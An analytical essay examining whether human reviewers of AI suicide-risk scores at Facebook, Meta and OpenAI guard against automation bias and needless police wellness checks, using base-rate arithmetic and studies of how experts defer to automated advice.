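# Whether human reviewers prevent over-reliance on AI suicide-risk scores and needless calls to police

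## How a suicide-risk score reaches a reviewer and then the police

A suicide-risk score is a number that a computer model assigns to a post, conversation or patient record to estimate a person's risk of suicide. Social media platforms, chatbot companies, schools and hospitals use these scores to find people who may need help, including people who have not asked for it. The response can range from showing a helpline number to sending police to the person's home. The models miss some people who are in danger and flag others who are not, such as students complaining about homework.

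Companies tend to answer worries about false alarms by promising human review. In *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI launched a feature that alerts a friend or relative whom the user has chosen. The company conceded that no system is perfect, but said that trained staff review every alert before it goes out, within an hour if possible. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, made a similar promise about warning parents whose teenagers seem to be at risk in chats with its assistant, Meta AI. Facebook (2018) had already promised, in its engineers' account of its detection system, that the technology would never remove people from the process.

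These assurances matter only if the reviewer stops false alarms that the model alone would have let through. The reviewer may fail to do so because the score changes what they believe about the case, or because they act on the score despite disagreeing with it.

### The basic terms

A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the value above which the system sends a case to a human or suggests an action. A flag is the signal that a case has passed the threshold, whether or not anyone sees the score. The reviewer is the person who judges a flagged case, usually called a moderator on platforms that employ people to review content. A system has a human in the loop if a person must decide before the model's output has an effect. An override is a reviewer's decision against that output. Escalation means passing a case to a specialist team or the emergency services. It may end in a wellness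 check (or welfare check), a visit by police or other responders to see whether a person is safe.

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than it deserves against other evidence. It can produce a commission error, in which someone acts on a wrong signal, as when a moderator reads a joke as a threat because the system flagged it. It can also produce an omission error, in which someone misses a real problem because the system did not flag it. Deference differs from automation bias because it means following the flag regardless of one's own reading of the case. For example, a moderator may still think a post is harmless but escalate it because the rules seem to require it.

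A high rate of agreement between reviewers and a model is little evidence of over-reliance, since a careful reviewer would also agree with a good model most of the time. Cases in which the model is wrong are more informative. How often the model is wrong depends partly on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the danger is real. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged or escalated cases in which the danger is real.

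### Facebook's system, step by step

Facebook's system is the most prominent example on social media, and the company has described much of it in public. For years Facebook relied on users to report worrying posts. *Ethics and artificial intelligence* (Pawson, Muriello and colleagues, 2018), an account by Facebook staff, describes four stages in the work: understanding, reactive reporting, queue prioritization and proactive reporting. In proactive reporting, software looks for posts that nobody has reported. This began in March 2017 with a limited test in the US, which Facebook announced in *Building a Safer Community With New Suicide Prevention Tools* (2017). That November, Guy Rosen's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* announced that Facebook was extending detection to other countries, though not to the European Union.

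The engineers' 2018 article explains how a post gets its score. They started with a list of words and phrases that experts associate with suicide, but it failed because people use the same words to mean different things. They give the example "I have so much homework I just wanna kill myself." So they trained a classifier, a program that learns from past examples to sort new ones, on posts that friends and family had reported and the reviewers' decisions about them.

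Their first classifier cut each text into chunks of varying length, called n-grams. "Sadness", "much sadness" and "so much sadness" would be three such chunks. A chunk that turned up much more often in suicidal posts than in the others got a positive weight, and a chunk with the opposite pattern got a negative one. In its simplest form a model of this kind adds up the weights:

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

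Here c is the number of times a chunk occurs in the text and w is its weight. The engineers built one classifier for the post and another for its comments, because friends can often interpret a post more accurately than software can. A reply such as "Are you OK?" is strong evidence that somebody who knows the writer is worried.

The two text scores then went into a second model, along with the time of day, the day of the week and the type of post (for instance, whether it was on the writer's own timeline or a friend's). This model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each sort cases through a series of branching tests. The forest's output is the average of the trees' predictions, according to *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018). If the result was "sufficiently high", the system sent the post to Community Operations, the department that reviews content.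 Facebook did not publish the threshold.

Later the engineers added three classifiers built on DeepText, Facebook's neural network for language. Two reanalyzed the posts and the comments. They trained the third to detect urgency, using individual comments on posts that reviewers had escalated to a second review for possible in-person intervention. People in imminent danger tended to get replies like "Tell me where you are", while less urgent posts drew replies like "Call anytime". Text accounted for about 80 percent of the weight in the best-performing version, and other factors, such as the number of reactions, made up the rest.

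According to the engineers' description, the final score measures how closely a post resembles earlier posts that Facebook had identified as expressing suicidal thoughts. A company representative made a stronger claim to the press. Business Insider India's *Inside Facebook's suicide algorithm* (2019) reports that the score ran from zero to one, with one representing the highest likelihood of "imminent harm". Resemblance to suicidal language is not the same as likelihood of imminent harm, and a reviewer who confused them would read far too much into a high score.

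The engineers also had two goals for the flag that were in tension. They wrote that they needed to keep false positives away from the review team so that help could reach people quickly, and that they ran a mix of classifiers to maximize recall, the share of real cases that a system catches. For any given model, lowering the threshold to catch more real cases also flags more false ones, which the reviewers then have to remove.

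A member of Community Operations first reviewed the post and decided whether the person might be at risk. If so, Facebook showed that person support options, such as helpline numbers and prompts to contact a friend. Facebook told Business Insider India that first reviewers saw posts without names. When they found a possible imminent risk, they escalated the post to a team with more experience of rapid response and more access to information about the writer. That team decided whether to ask for a wellness check. Rosen mentions automation that gave staff quicker access to the right responders' contact details at this stage.

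### What Meta describes now

Since September 2021, the engineers' article and Card's have both carried a notice that they may be out of date, which refers readers to the company's Safety Center. Meta's *Suicide prevention* page, the current account there, gives much less detail about the technology. It still mentions using pattern recognition on phrases and worried comments, and using artificial intelligence to set the order in which staff review reported posts, videos and livestreams. Meta says Community Operations "can quickly decide" whether a post breaks the rules and whether to recommend contacting emergency responders, and adds that "speed is critical". A post goes through the same review whether a friend reported it or the software found it.

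This description does not mention the separate specialist team. The word "recommend" means that someone else could make the final decision, but Meta does not say who. Under Meta's equally brief *Suicide, Self-Injury, and Eating Disorders* policy, the company contacts local emergency services if Community Operations is concerned about immediate harm.

The larger change is in the material under review. The 2018 system scored posts and friends' comments on them. In July 2026 Meta announced that a dedicated AI system now looks for signs of suicide risk in teenagers' conversations with Meta AI. Reviewers of these conversations have no friends' comments to read, which the engineers once called a crucial layer of context. Meta also said it was building the ability to contact emergency services about conversations with Meta AI, for adults as well as teenagers. It had already made more than 19,000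 such referrals from Facebook and Instagram in the previous year. The company is also extending its parental alerts, which started on Instagram, to parents who supervise teenagers' Facebook accounts, according to Engadget's *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*.

OpenAI instead sends its Trusted Contact alerts to someone the user picked in advance. In an earlier statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement at the time, out of respect for users' privacy. A reviewer's mistake does less harm when the alert goes to a chosen friend than when it goes to the police.

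Under Meta's new arrangement, when a teenager's intent is ambiguous, the company will "err on the side of caution" and alert the parent, accepting that some alerts will turn out to have no real cause. Reviewers following this rule can stop only the clearly unfounded alerts. Meta also promises manual review of every flagged chat "as we continue to improve our detection", which leaves open whether the review will continue afterwards, whereas Facebook's engineers had said that human review would never end.

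### Where the model acts on the reviewer

The model first influences reviewers by helping to select the posts they see, which are those that score above the threshold and those that users report. Reviewers can reject a flag, so they have a chance to correct a false alarm. But they never see a dangerous post that scored too low and that nobody reported, so this kind of human review does little to prevent misses.

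The software then decides the order in which moderators open reports, including those submitted by users. Rosen wrote that reports Facebook had marked as needing immediate attention reached local authorities twice as quickly as others. This could be because the software ranks well, so the gravest cases wait the least, or because moderators examine reports marked urgent less carefully. The figure does not show which explanation is right, because it covers the whole time to escalation and leaves out how long moderators spent on each report and how many they turned down.

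The third point of influence is the reviewer's screen, where a review tool could show the score itself, or a label such as "high risk", beside the post. In these published descriptions, from 2017 to 2026, neither Facebook nor Meta says whether reviewers see the score. The closest detail is Rosen's description of a tool that lets reviewers jump to the moments in a video that drew the most comments, reactions and reports. This tool gives reviewers context but also steers them toward the most alarming minutes.

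Hiding the score would not make the reviewer independent of the model, though. A moderator who knows how the queue works can tell that a post near the top scored high, and that a post the software found without a user report passed the threshold. Meta says that user reports and the software's own reports get the same review, but the software orders both, so the moderator can still infer roughly how a post scored.

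How much weight does such a signal deserve? Less than it seems to, for a reason that is easy to overlook. The model computed its score mostly from the words of the post and the comments, and the reviewer is about to read those same words. Suppose the reviewer has everything the model had and weighs it correctly. Then the flag adds nothing:

P(danger | post and flag) = P(danger | post)

A moderator who finds a post worrying, and then grows more certain because the system flagged it too, has counted the same evidence twice. It is still reasonable to treat a flag as a prompt to look again, because reviewers get tired and misread slang, and the model has learned from far more posts than any of them can remember. Automation bias begins when a reviewer gives the flag more weight than that, as though the system had separate information about the person.

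### Marks's argument and Facebook's answers

In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* (2019), law professor Mason Marks argues that healthcare providers, social media platforms and police may all rely too much on suicide predictions. Marks distinguishes medical suicide prediction, which uses patient records and is governed by health law and research ethics rules, from what Marks calls social suicide prediction, which uses people's behaviour online and elsewhere and is almost unregulated.

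The case is strongest for healthcare. Marks suggests that providers may find a prediction hard to ignore even when they disagree with it and suspect a false positive, and that doctors have a legal incentive to follow it because a patient might attempt suicide after they override it. Marks quotes Melissa Chan and colleagues, who reviewed the risk scales that clinicians use after self-harm and warned that over-reliance on risk factors could give clinicians and managers false reassurance. Their review dealt with clinical checklists, and neither it nor anything else in Marks's article measures how moderators or police officers respond to a machine's score. For those two groups, the claim remains a reasonable suspicion.

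Marks also notes that American police may enter a home without a warrant if they reasonably believe that entry is necessary to prevent physical harm, and an imminent suicide attempt clearly qualifies. But the officers do not know how accurate the company's system is, and the public does not know what information the company gives them. Marks doubts that a prediction of unknown accuracy should be enough to set aside the protection of a warrant. The resemblance score reaches the police as a large company's report that somebody may be about to die, and the officers have little means of tracing that report back to the evidence.

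*Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More*, an essay Marks wrote for The Regulatory Review in the same year, opens with a summary in which a particularly high score may lead Facebook to contact the police. The essay mentions the moderators only later, so the summary omits two human decisions. How accurately it describes the score's effect depends on how often those decisions differ from the score.

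Facebook spokeswoman Emily Cain answered Marks's e-mailed questions about the reviewers. She wrote that Community Operations had thousands of people worldwide, including a dedicated group specifically trained in suicide and self-harm. When there were signs of imminent risk, she said, a specialized team did an additional review before any referral for a wellness check. Its members had worked in American and foreign law enforcement, on rape and suicide hotlines, in social services and in crisis centres. Cain also said that Facebook audited its handling of suicide content, as it did for all its content, but she declined to give details.

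Marks had also asked what criteria the staff used to decide when to contact police, but the reply that Marks prints contains none. Marks concluded that the staff's backgrounds might seem reassuring, but that the program was hard to evaluate without knowing more about their credentials and how they reach decisions. This seems right. Years on a suicide hotline should help a person tell despair from exasperation, but they do not show how that person handles a case that the software has ranked as urgent and a colleague has already escalated. Card describes a stock of posts that worried users had reported and Facebook's reviewers had judged harmless, so the reviewers could reject a report. However, those reports came from people, and neither Cain's answers nor the company's articles give a rejection rate for posts flagged by the model.

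## What a human check adds when real danger is rare

Without knowing how often Facebook's reviewers reject the model's flags, outsiders cannot calculate how much the reviewers improve on the model. They can still use simple arithmetic to work out how much a reviewer could add, and how fast that contribution shrinks once the reviewer starts deferring to the flags.

Almost every post on a large platform is harmless, so a model that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless posts can still produce far more false alarms than there are dangerous posts. With a base rate this low, even a good model can have a very low positive predictive value, meaning that only a small share of the posts it flags are dangerous.

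### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a platform scans 1,000,000 posts, and 100 of them show that the writer is in imminent danger. The model catches 90% of those, which gives 90 true flags. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 posts, which gives 9,999 false flags. The positive predictive value is

90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

More than 99 in every 100 flags are false, even though the model is right about 99% of all posts.

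Now a reviewer reads all 10,089 flagged posts and calls the police about those that seem dangerous. The reviewer recognises 80% of the true cases and clears 95% of the false ones. This results in 72 true calls and about 500 false ones, so even after review, only 12.6% of the calls are true. The reviewer misses 18 people whom the model had correctly flagged, and spares about 9,500 others a needless police visit.

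The same result follows from likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the rate at which a signal appears when the danger is real, divided by the rate at which it appears when there is none. The model's is 90% / 1% = 90, and the reviewer's is 80% / 5% = 16. Before anyone has looked at a post, the odds that it shows real danger are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying gives the odds after both checks:

1/9,999 × 90 × 16 = 0.144, or about 1 to 7

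The reviewer's whole contribution is that factor of 16.

### What happens when the reviewer follows the flag

Let d be the share of flags that the reviewer follows regardless of their own reading. On the remaining flags, the reviewer judges as well as before. Then

true calls = 90 × [d + (1 − d) × 0.8]

false calls = 9,999 × [d + (1 − d) × 0.05]

| Deference (d) | True calls | False calls | Share of calls that are true | Reviewer's likelihood ratio |
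|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 500 | 12.6% | 16 |
| 0.1 | 74 | 1,450 | 4.8% | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 81 | 5,249 | 1.5% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 1 |

A reviewer who judges every post independently makes about 7 false calls for each true one. Deferring to the AI on only one flag in ten nearly triples the number of false calls, because there are 111 false flags for every true one and almost every flag accepted without independent review is false. Deferring on half the flags (d = 0.5) reaches 9 more people in real danger than independent review does, but adds about 4,750 false calls. That is roughly 528 false calls for each extra person reached, and the ratio is the same at every level of deference.

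In the formula, reviewers are equally likely to defer on any flag. Real reviewers may defer mostly on the highest scores, and if true cases are concentrated there, the harm would be smaller than the table's estimates.

Automation bias would change the 80% and the 95% themselves, because a reviewer who believes the score reads the post differently. If a visible score led reviewers to clear only 85% of the false flags, they would make about 1,500 false calls, nearly the same number as with d = 0.1. A company therefore could not tell the two failures apart by counting false calls alone.

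In either case, reviewers add something only when they judge the post independently of the flag. If they always defer to the flag, the platform pays for 10,089 reviews and makes the same calls to police it would have made using the model alone.

### Whether the reviewer's errors are independent

Even a reviewer who never defers to the model may be less independent of it than the example assumes. Suppose the 95% came from a test on ordinary harmless posts. It would carry over to flagged posts only if the reviewer's mistakes were unrelated to the model's. But the harmless posts that a model flags are the ones that most resemble dangerous posts. If the reviewer never deferred but could clear only 70% of them, there would be about 3,000 false calls, and 2.3% of calls would be true.

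Facebook's engineers trained the model on reviewers' past decisions, including their escalations, so the model and the reviewers are likely to make the same errors. The model learns what reviewers find alarming. If reviewers regularly misread a certain kind of dark joke, the model will learn to flag it, and the next reviewer is likely to misread it too. The reviewer's agreement with the model then looks like confirmation but only repeats the earlier mistake.

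Such a model can also learn from decisions in which reviewers deferred to a flag. In the example with d = 0.5, about 98.5% of the posts that led to calls were harmless. If the company used those calls as examples of real danger to train the next version, that version would learn to flag more posts like them. Facebook's engineers trained their first classifier on posts that friends and family had reported, so the reviewers had no flag from that model to follow. They did not say whether they trained later versions on reviewers' decisions about the model's own flags.

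Marks objects that Facebook's system may only predict what users and moderators perceive as suicide risk. Cain, the Facebook spokeswoman, told Marks that the company usually does not know how wellness checks turn out, because first responders usually keep the outcome confidential, though they occasionally report back. Marks could not establish whether Facebook used even those few reports to improve the model. Marks's essay in The Regulatory Review contrasts this with medical research, where a researcher who finds the words "goodbye world, I've had enough" in a patient's record can read on to see whether the patient attempted suicide. Facebook cannot check outcomes this way, and Marks concludes that its approach is "inherently inaccurate".

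That conclusion is a little too strong, because outcomes are an imperfect test of an alarm. If someone posts a farewell and a friend or a police visit then prevents an attempt, the alarm will look false even though the danger was real. Reviewers' readings are a reasonable label for whether a post expresses suicidal intent. Still, the lack of outcome data is a serious gap, because without it the company has little chance of discovering which posts its reviewers consistently misjudge. An audit that compares one reviewer's decision with another's will miss any error they share.

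The same problem affects newer work on crisis conversations. *Text Psychometrics* (2026) describes a model that used the first part of a conversation to predict whether emergency services would intervene, which happened in 9% of the test set. Mentions of lethal means, mentions of overdose, and the texter writing more than the counsellor were among the best predictors. But people decide whether to intervene, so a model can predict interventions well without predicting suicide well.

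Hospital data give some idea of how much two checks can overlap. In *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification*, Goklish, Haroz and colleagues (2026) studied 26,896 visits by adults to an emergency department of the Indian Health Service. A suicide attempt or death followed within 90 days of 102 visits (0.4%). They compared a short questionnaire about suicidal thoughts, which patients answered on paper or aloud, with a model that used patients' records. Of the visits the model ranked in the top 5% for risk, 3.5% were followed by an attempt or death. Requiring a positive questionnaire as well raised this to only 5.0%, while the share of cases caught fell from 43% to 13%.

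The published rates imply that the questionnaire had a likelihood ratio of about 6 across all visits but only about 1.5 among the visits the model flagged. Had the ratio stayed at 6 among flagged visits, the two checks together would have been right about 18% of the time. One likely reason for the drop is that the model already used earlier questionnaire results and records of suicidal thoughts. Patients with that kind of history may often answer yes whether or not an attempt follows.

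These estimates are rough because the two checks together caught very few true cases. The 95% confidence interval for the 5.0% figure runs from 1.4% to 8.6%. A fixed questionnaire is also cruder than a moderator's reading of a post. Even so, a second check that uses much the same evidence as the first will add less than its accuracy when used alone suggests.

A person can add more by bringing new information. Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues (2022), in *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*, combined face-to-face screening results with a model's predictions for 120,398 adult patient encounters. The combination predicted suicide attempts better than either did alone. Neither source could by itself rule out a patient the other had flagged, so this approach did not lose cases as Goklish and colleagues' two-step version did.

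Risk scores based on online text often lack context. *In their own words* (2026) presents case studies of what adolescents typed on their phones before being hospitalized for suicide-related reasons. Language software detected clear warning signs in single entries well, but it missed risks that showed only across many entries, such as conflict with family. A reviewer who can see the person's history might catch these. Facebook's specialist team was therefore better placed to correct the model than the first reviewers, who knew less about the writer.

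### How accurate suicide prediction is

The invented model is much more accurate than most real ones. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed patients over time, the models flagged 45% of those who died by suicide and 5% of those who did not. Their likelihood ratio was about 10, compared with 90 in the example. Of the patients they flagged, 6% died by suicide. For self-harm that led to hospital treatment, the figure was 17%.

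Spittal and colleagues then calculated the positive predictive value that a likelihood ratio of 10 would give at different base rates. For suicide in the general population, at 0.01% a year, it would be 0.1%. Among people discharged from hospital after self-harm, it would be 17% for suicide, at 2% a year, and 66% for repeated self-harm, at 16% a year. The model is equally good at telling people apart in all three cases, so the differences come only from the base rates.

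Spittal and colleagues concluded that the models are too inaccurate either for screening or for deciding who gets intensive treatment. They also considered having a model flag patients for a clinician to assess. The algorithms fully met one of 12 accepted principles for a screening programme and partly met another. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 underlying studies to be at low risk of bias.

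In 2019, Belsher and colleagues reviewed 17 models and found that in most of them, no more than 1% of flagged patients went on to die by suicide, according to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026). The 2019 review's simulations also produced a very large number of false positives, according to *Suicide Prediction Modeling*, a summary by the Suicide Prevention Resource Center. The 6% in the newer review assumes a base rate of 0.7% a year, many times that of the general population, so it doesn't necessarily show progress.

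How often a flag is right also depends on the outcome it is meant to predict. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (2018), Gregory Simon and colleagues found that among mental health patients with scores in the top 5%, 5.4% attempted suicide within 90 days and 0.26% died by suicide. The same flag was therefore right about twenty times as often for attempts as for deaths.

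By contrast, Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2025) reported high accuracy in *Considerations for evaluating the practical utility of machine learning in suicide risk*. Using records from Maryland, they flagged only the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk. Among hospital patients, their best model was correct for 96% of those it flagged and caught 47% of the suicides. But they compared people who had died by suicide with a capped sample of living patients, which made suicide more common in the data than in the population. When they compared suicides with other deaths instead, the same type of model was correct for only 20% of those it flagged, at a threshold that caught about half the suicides. Some of the original accuracy may therefore have come from distinguishing patients who had died from those still living. They say the method still needs rigorous testing on new data.

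Clinicians do not predict suicidal behaviour well either. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* (2021) cites a meta-analysis by Woodford and colleagues in which clinicians identified 31% of the patients who later harmed themselves and correctly cleared 85% of those who did not. A reviewer with those rates would turn the example's 10,089 flags into 28 correct calls and 1,500 false ones, so only 1.8% of the calls would be correct. *Prediction of suicide attempts using clinician assessment* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,818 psychiatric patients in an emergency department. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the clinicians' predictions scored 0.67 for attempts within one month and 0.60 within six.

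### Recognising danger in a post

A moderator judges whether the person who wrote a post is in danger now, whereas the hospital studies are about whether a patient will harm themselves over the following weeks, months or years. An explicit message about a plan for tonight may be far easier to judge than a patient's chances over the next year. But a shorter period also means a lower base rate. Spittal and colleagues note that 6.5% of patients harm themselves in the year after they leave a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% in the first four weeks. The hospital figures therefore show how hard long-range prediction is, but they aren't estimates of how often moderators are wrong.

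The evidence on text is more limited. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (2026), between 0.06% and 0.39% of entries contained suicide-related language, depending on the dataset, and most of those did not express a genuine, current wish to die. Phone entries differ from social media posts, but these adolescents were at high risk, so 0.01% is not an unduly low base rate for imminent danger among all users.

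Language models have the same problem with false alarms. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a screening system on 250 posts. The system flagged 90% of the posts from SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum about suicidal thoughts, but also about 23% of the posts from forums on depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder, which the test counted as safe. Some of those flags may have been justified, because the test labeled each post by the forum it came from. If one post in a hundred on such forums showed real danger, about 4% of the flags from a system with these rates would be correct.

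A test set cannot show how a system would perform on a live platform. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) cautions that it used deliberately chosen posts, while the overwhelming majority of real traffic carries no sign of risk. It also separates whether a post is about suicide from how severe the danger is, a distinction that a single score can blur. A planned follow-up would measure how many alerts are true at a realistic base rate, which the paper describes as a first for this line of research.

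### When a weak prediction is good enough

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, defend suicide prediction by arguing that a low positive predictive value may not matter if the flag does the person no harm and the response brings other benefits. They think the right threshold depends on what happens to the people who score above it, so a model could be useful for one response but not for another.

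*Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) uses an economic model to estimate what share of flagged patients would have to go on to attempt suicide for an intervention to be worth the money. For safety planning and follow-up phone calls, at about $96 per patient, the share is 0.8%. For a course of cognitive behavioural therapy, at about $1,088, it is 1.7%. Both calculations include an in-person evaluation of everyone the risk model flags. Spittal and colleagues answer that a risk threshold high enough to single out a small group will miss most of the people who later harm themselves, many of whom could also have benefited.

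Simon has compared a false alarm about suicide to one from a car's blind-spot warning, which only makes the driver wait before changing lanes. Marks accepts the comparison for gentle responses, such as a referral to a counselling centre, but rejects it for calls to the police. Goklish and colleagues likewise think more false positives are acceptable when the response is a brief safety assessment than when it is involuntary hospitalization.

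The disagreement comes down to a simple condition. If p is the share of flagged people in real danger, B the benefit of reaching one of them and H the harm of a false alarm, then acting on a flag is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

In the invented example, acting on every flag makes sense only if reaching one person in danger does more good than 111 false alarms do harm. Sending a message with a helpline number might well meet that condition without a reviewer. For police visits, an independent reviewer reduces the false alarms to about 7 for each person reached. If the reviewer defers to the flag instead, each further person reached comes with about 528 more false visits. Few people who saw these numbers would accept that trade, which a reviewer makes by following the flag "to be safe".

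## How seeing a score changes a moderator's judgement

Researchers have measured the influence of automated judgements on pilots, doctors, teachers and paid online workers, and at least once on professional content moderators. None of the experiments described below tested moderators who judge suicidal posts, but some tested people in conditions close enough to a moderator's to be informative.

### How a flag changes a belief

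The simplest influence is anchoring. People who see a number before they make an estimate tend to end up too close to it. A weighted average is one way to describe this:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own reading + w × score shown

Suppose a moderator would rate the danger in a post at 2 out of 10, and the AI scores it 8. If the moderator gives the score a weight (w) of 0.5, they settle on 5, which might be enough to escalate the post. Giving the score some weight makes sense when it contains information that the moderator lacks, but a suicide-risk score adds little information beyond the post itself.

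A flag can also change which words the moderator notices. Suppose someone posts, "I'm done, can't do this any more, three exams in one week." Someone who sees it in a friend's feed will probably notice the exams. A moderator who finds it in a queue of suspected suicide cases starts by looking for evidence that the flag is right, so they are more likely to notice "I'm done" and may read the exams as the cause of a crisis.

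Moderators who are short of time may rely on the flag without checking at all. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call this the cognitive-heuristic account of automation bias, in which people save effort by using the automated cue instead of looking for evidence. They contrast it with an overtrust account, in which people overestimate the system's abilities because of its reputation or because it has been right before.

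These accounts predict different mistakes. A moderator who is saving effort escalates the exam post without opening the comments. A moderator who overtrusts the system opens them and finds a friend wishing the writer luck, but still escalates, assuming the software detected something else. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when people do not look at the contrary evidence, and strong automation bias when they see it and follow the system anyway.

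Whether reviewers are more likely to trust a score too much or to skip checking it may depend on how easily they can reach the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues cite work by Skitka and colleagues in which people's faith in computers strongly predicted whether they followed a wrong recommendation when all the facts were in plain view. Vigilance mattered more when the facts took effort to find. Under Facebook's 2018 arrangement, overtrust would therefore be the bigger worry for first reviewers, who had little beyond the post itself, while skipping checks would be the bigger worry for the specialist team, which could look up more about the writer.

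In a classic 1992 aviation experiment, Mosier and colleagues put pilots in a simulated engine fire, during which an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots who received this advice followed it, while 25% of those using a traditional checklist shut down the wrong engine. The second figure is important because it shows how many pilots would have made this commission error anyway. Several newer experiments have no such comparison group.

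People can defer to an AI system that has only a short record. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. It is unclear how much of this effect came from the 10 correct suggestions, because every radiologist saw them.

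### When people trust the system too little

People also make the opposite mistake. After seeing an algorithm err, many reject its advice even when it is more accurate than they are, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) mention in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* that they once let a model report toxic comments on a Reddit forum, and the forum's moderators asked them to shut it down because so many of the reports were false. That request may have been sensible rather than a case of aversion, since every false report took up the moderators' time.

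The same person can trust a system too little in one way and too much in another. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that giving AI predictions to professional radiologists did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, but they also treated each prediction as statistically independent of what they already knew. A moderator who takes a flag as separate evidence double counts in the same way. Giving the radiologists contextual information did improve their performance.

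In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants adjusted their judgements too little towards the AI's prediction, largely because they were overconfident about their own information. Yet they put in less effort when the AI was confident. If moderators behave the same way, they could have a low opinion of the scores and still read high-scoring posts less carefully, so asking them how much they trust the system would not reveal the problem.

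### What happens when experts get wrong advice

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports one of the largest recent experiments on whether professionals correct an obviously wrong score. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise, a list marking its five answers as right or wrong, and a score of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the fair grade was 8 and the score was too harsh. For the others, only one was right, so the fair grade was 2 and the score was too lenient. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the score, and the rest read that an AI system had. Each teacher then graded the exercise themselves.

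In the harsh case, the teachers' grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade when the score came from a colleague, and 1.6 points when it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the distance from the fair grade by 0.3 points, or 22%. In the lenient case, the label made no significant difference.

The gap of 1.4 points matters more than the difference between the labels. A teacher who left the harsh score unchanged would have been 3 points off. Even when teachers thought a person had made the error, they corrected only about half of it on average, though they could have found it by counting ticks. If they would otherwise have given the fair grade, w in the formula above is about 0.46 for the colleague's score and 0.53 for the AI's. On that assumption, most of the influence came from seeing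 a score at all, and a company would gain little by hiding that a machine produced it. But no group of teachers graded without a score, so part of the gap may have other causes, such as the habit of allowing for a student's circumstances.

Goulas and colleagues attribute the label's effect mainly to teachers letting the harsh score stand because they thought the AI was competent. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because the teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own grades and, according to the article, considered the AI less able than a human colleague in both cases.

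A false suicide alarm, like a harsh score, makes things look worse than they are. Whether moderators accept a machine's alarms too readily and question its reassurances is still unknown. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* found no evidence that the type of error affected how willing people were to follow an AI. But its participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task, and they may have had no reason to regard a false positive as better or worse than a false negative. Suicide moderators do have a reason, so the finding may not apply to them.

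Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024, *Trust and reliance on AI*) found in a domain-independent experiment that merely knowing advice came from an AI led people to rely on it too much. They followed it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. Some may have changed their minds, while others may have gone along with advice they still thought was wrong, and the two can't be told apart from the final choice alone.

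Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians had access to the original recommendations, and the other half had access to a set in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six.

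Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The flawed set had errors in only half the cases, so the loss on those cases may have been closer to 28 points. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not that it is worse than no advice.

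*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* studied clinicians diagnosing autism in children, a task closer to mental-health assessment. The clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a decision-support system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. Some of this difference may arise because cases that are hard for the software are also hard for people. The clinicians felt somewhat more confident with the system switched on, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .058). Their confidence was not related to whether the system was right.

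Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's makes it clearer who changed their mind. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) did this with medical experts assessing tissue samples. In 560 assessments, the experts crossed a 25% cut-off to agree with the AI 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. The paper therefore puts the rate of automation bias at about 7% (38 of 560).

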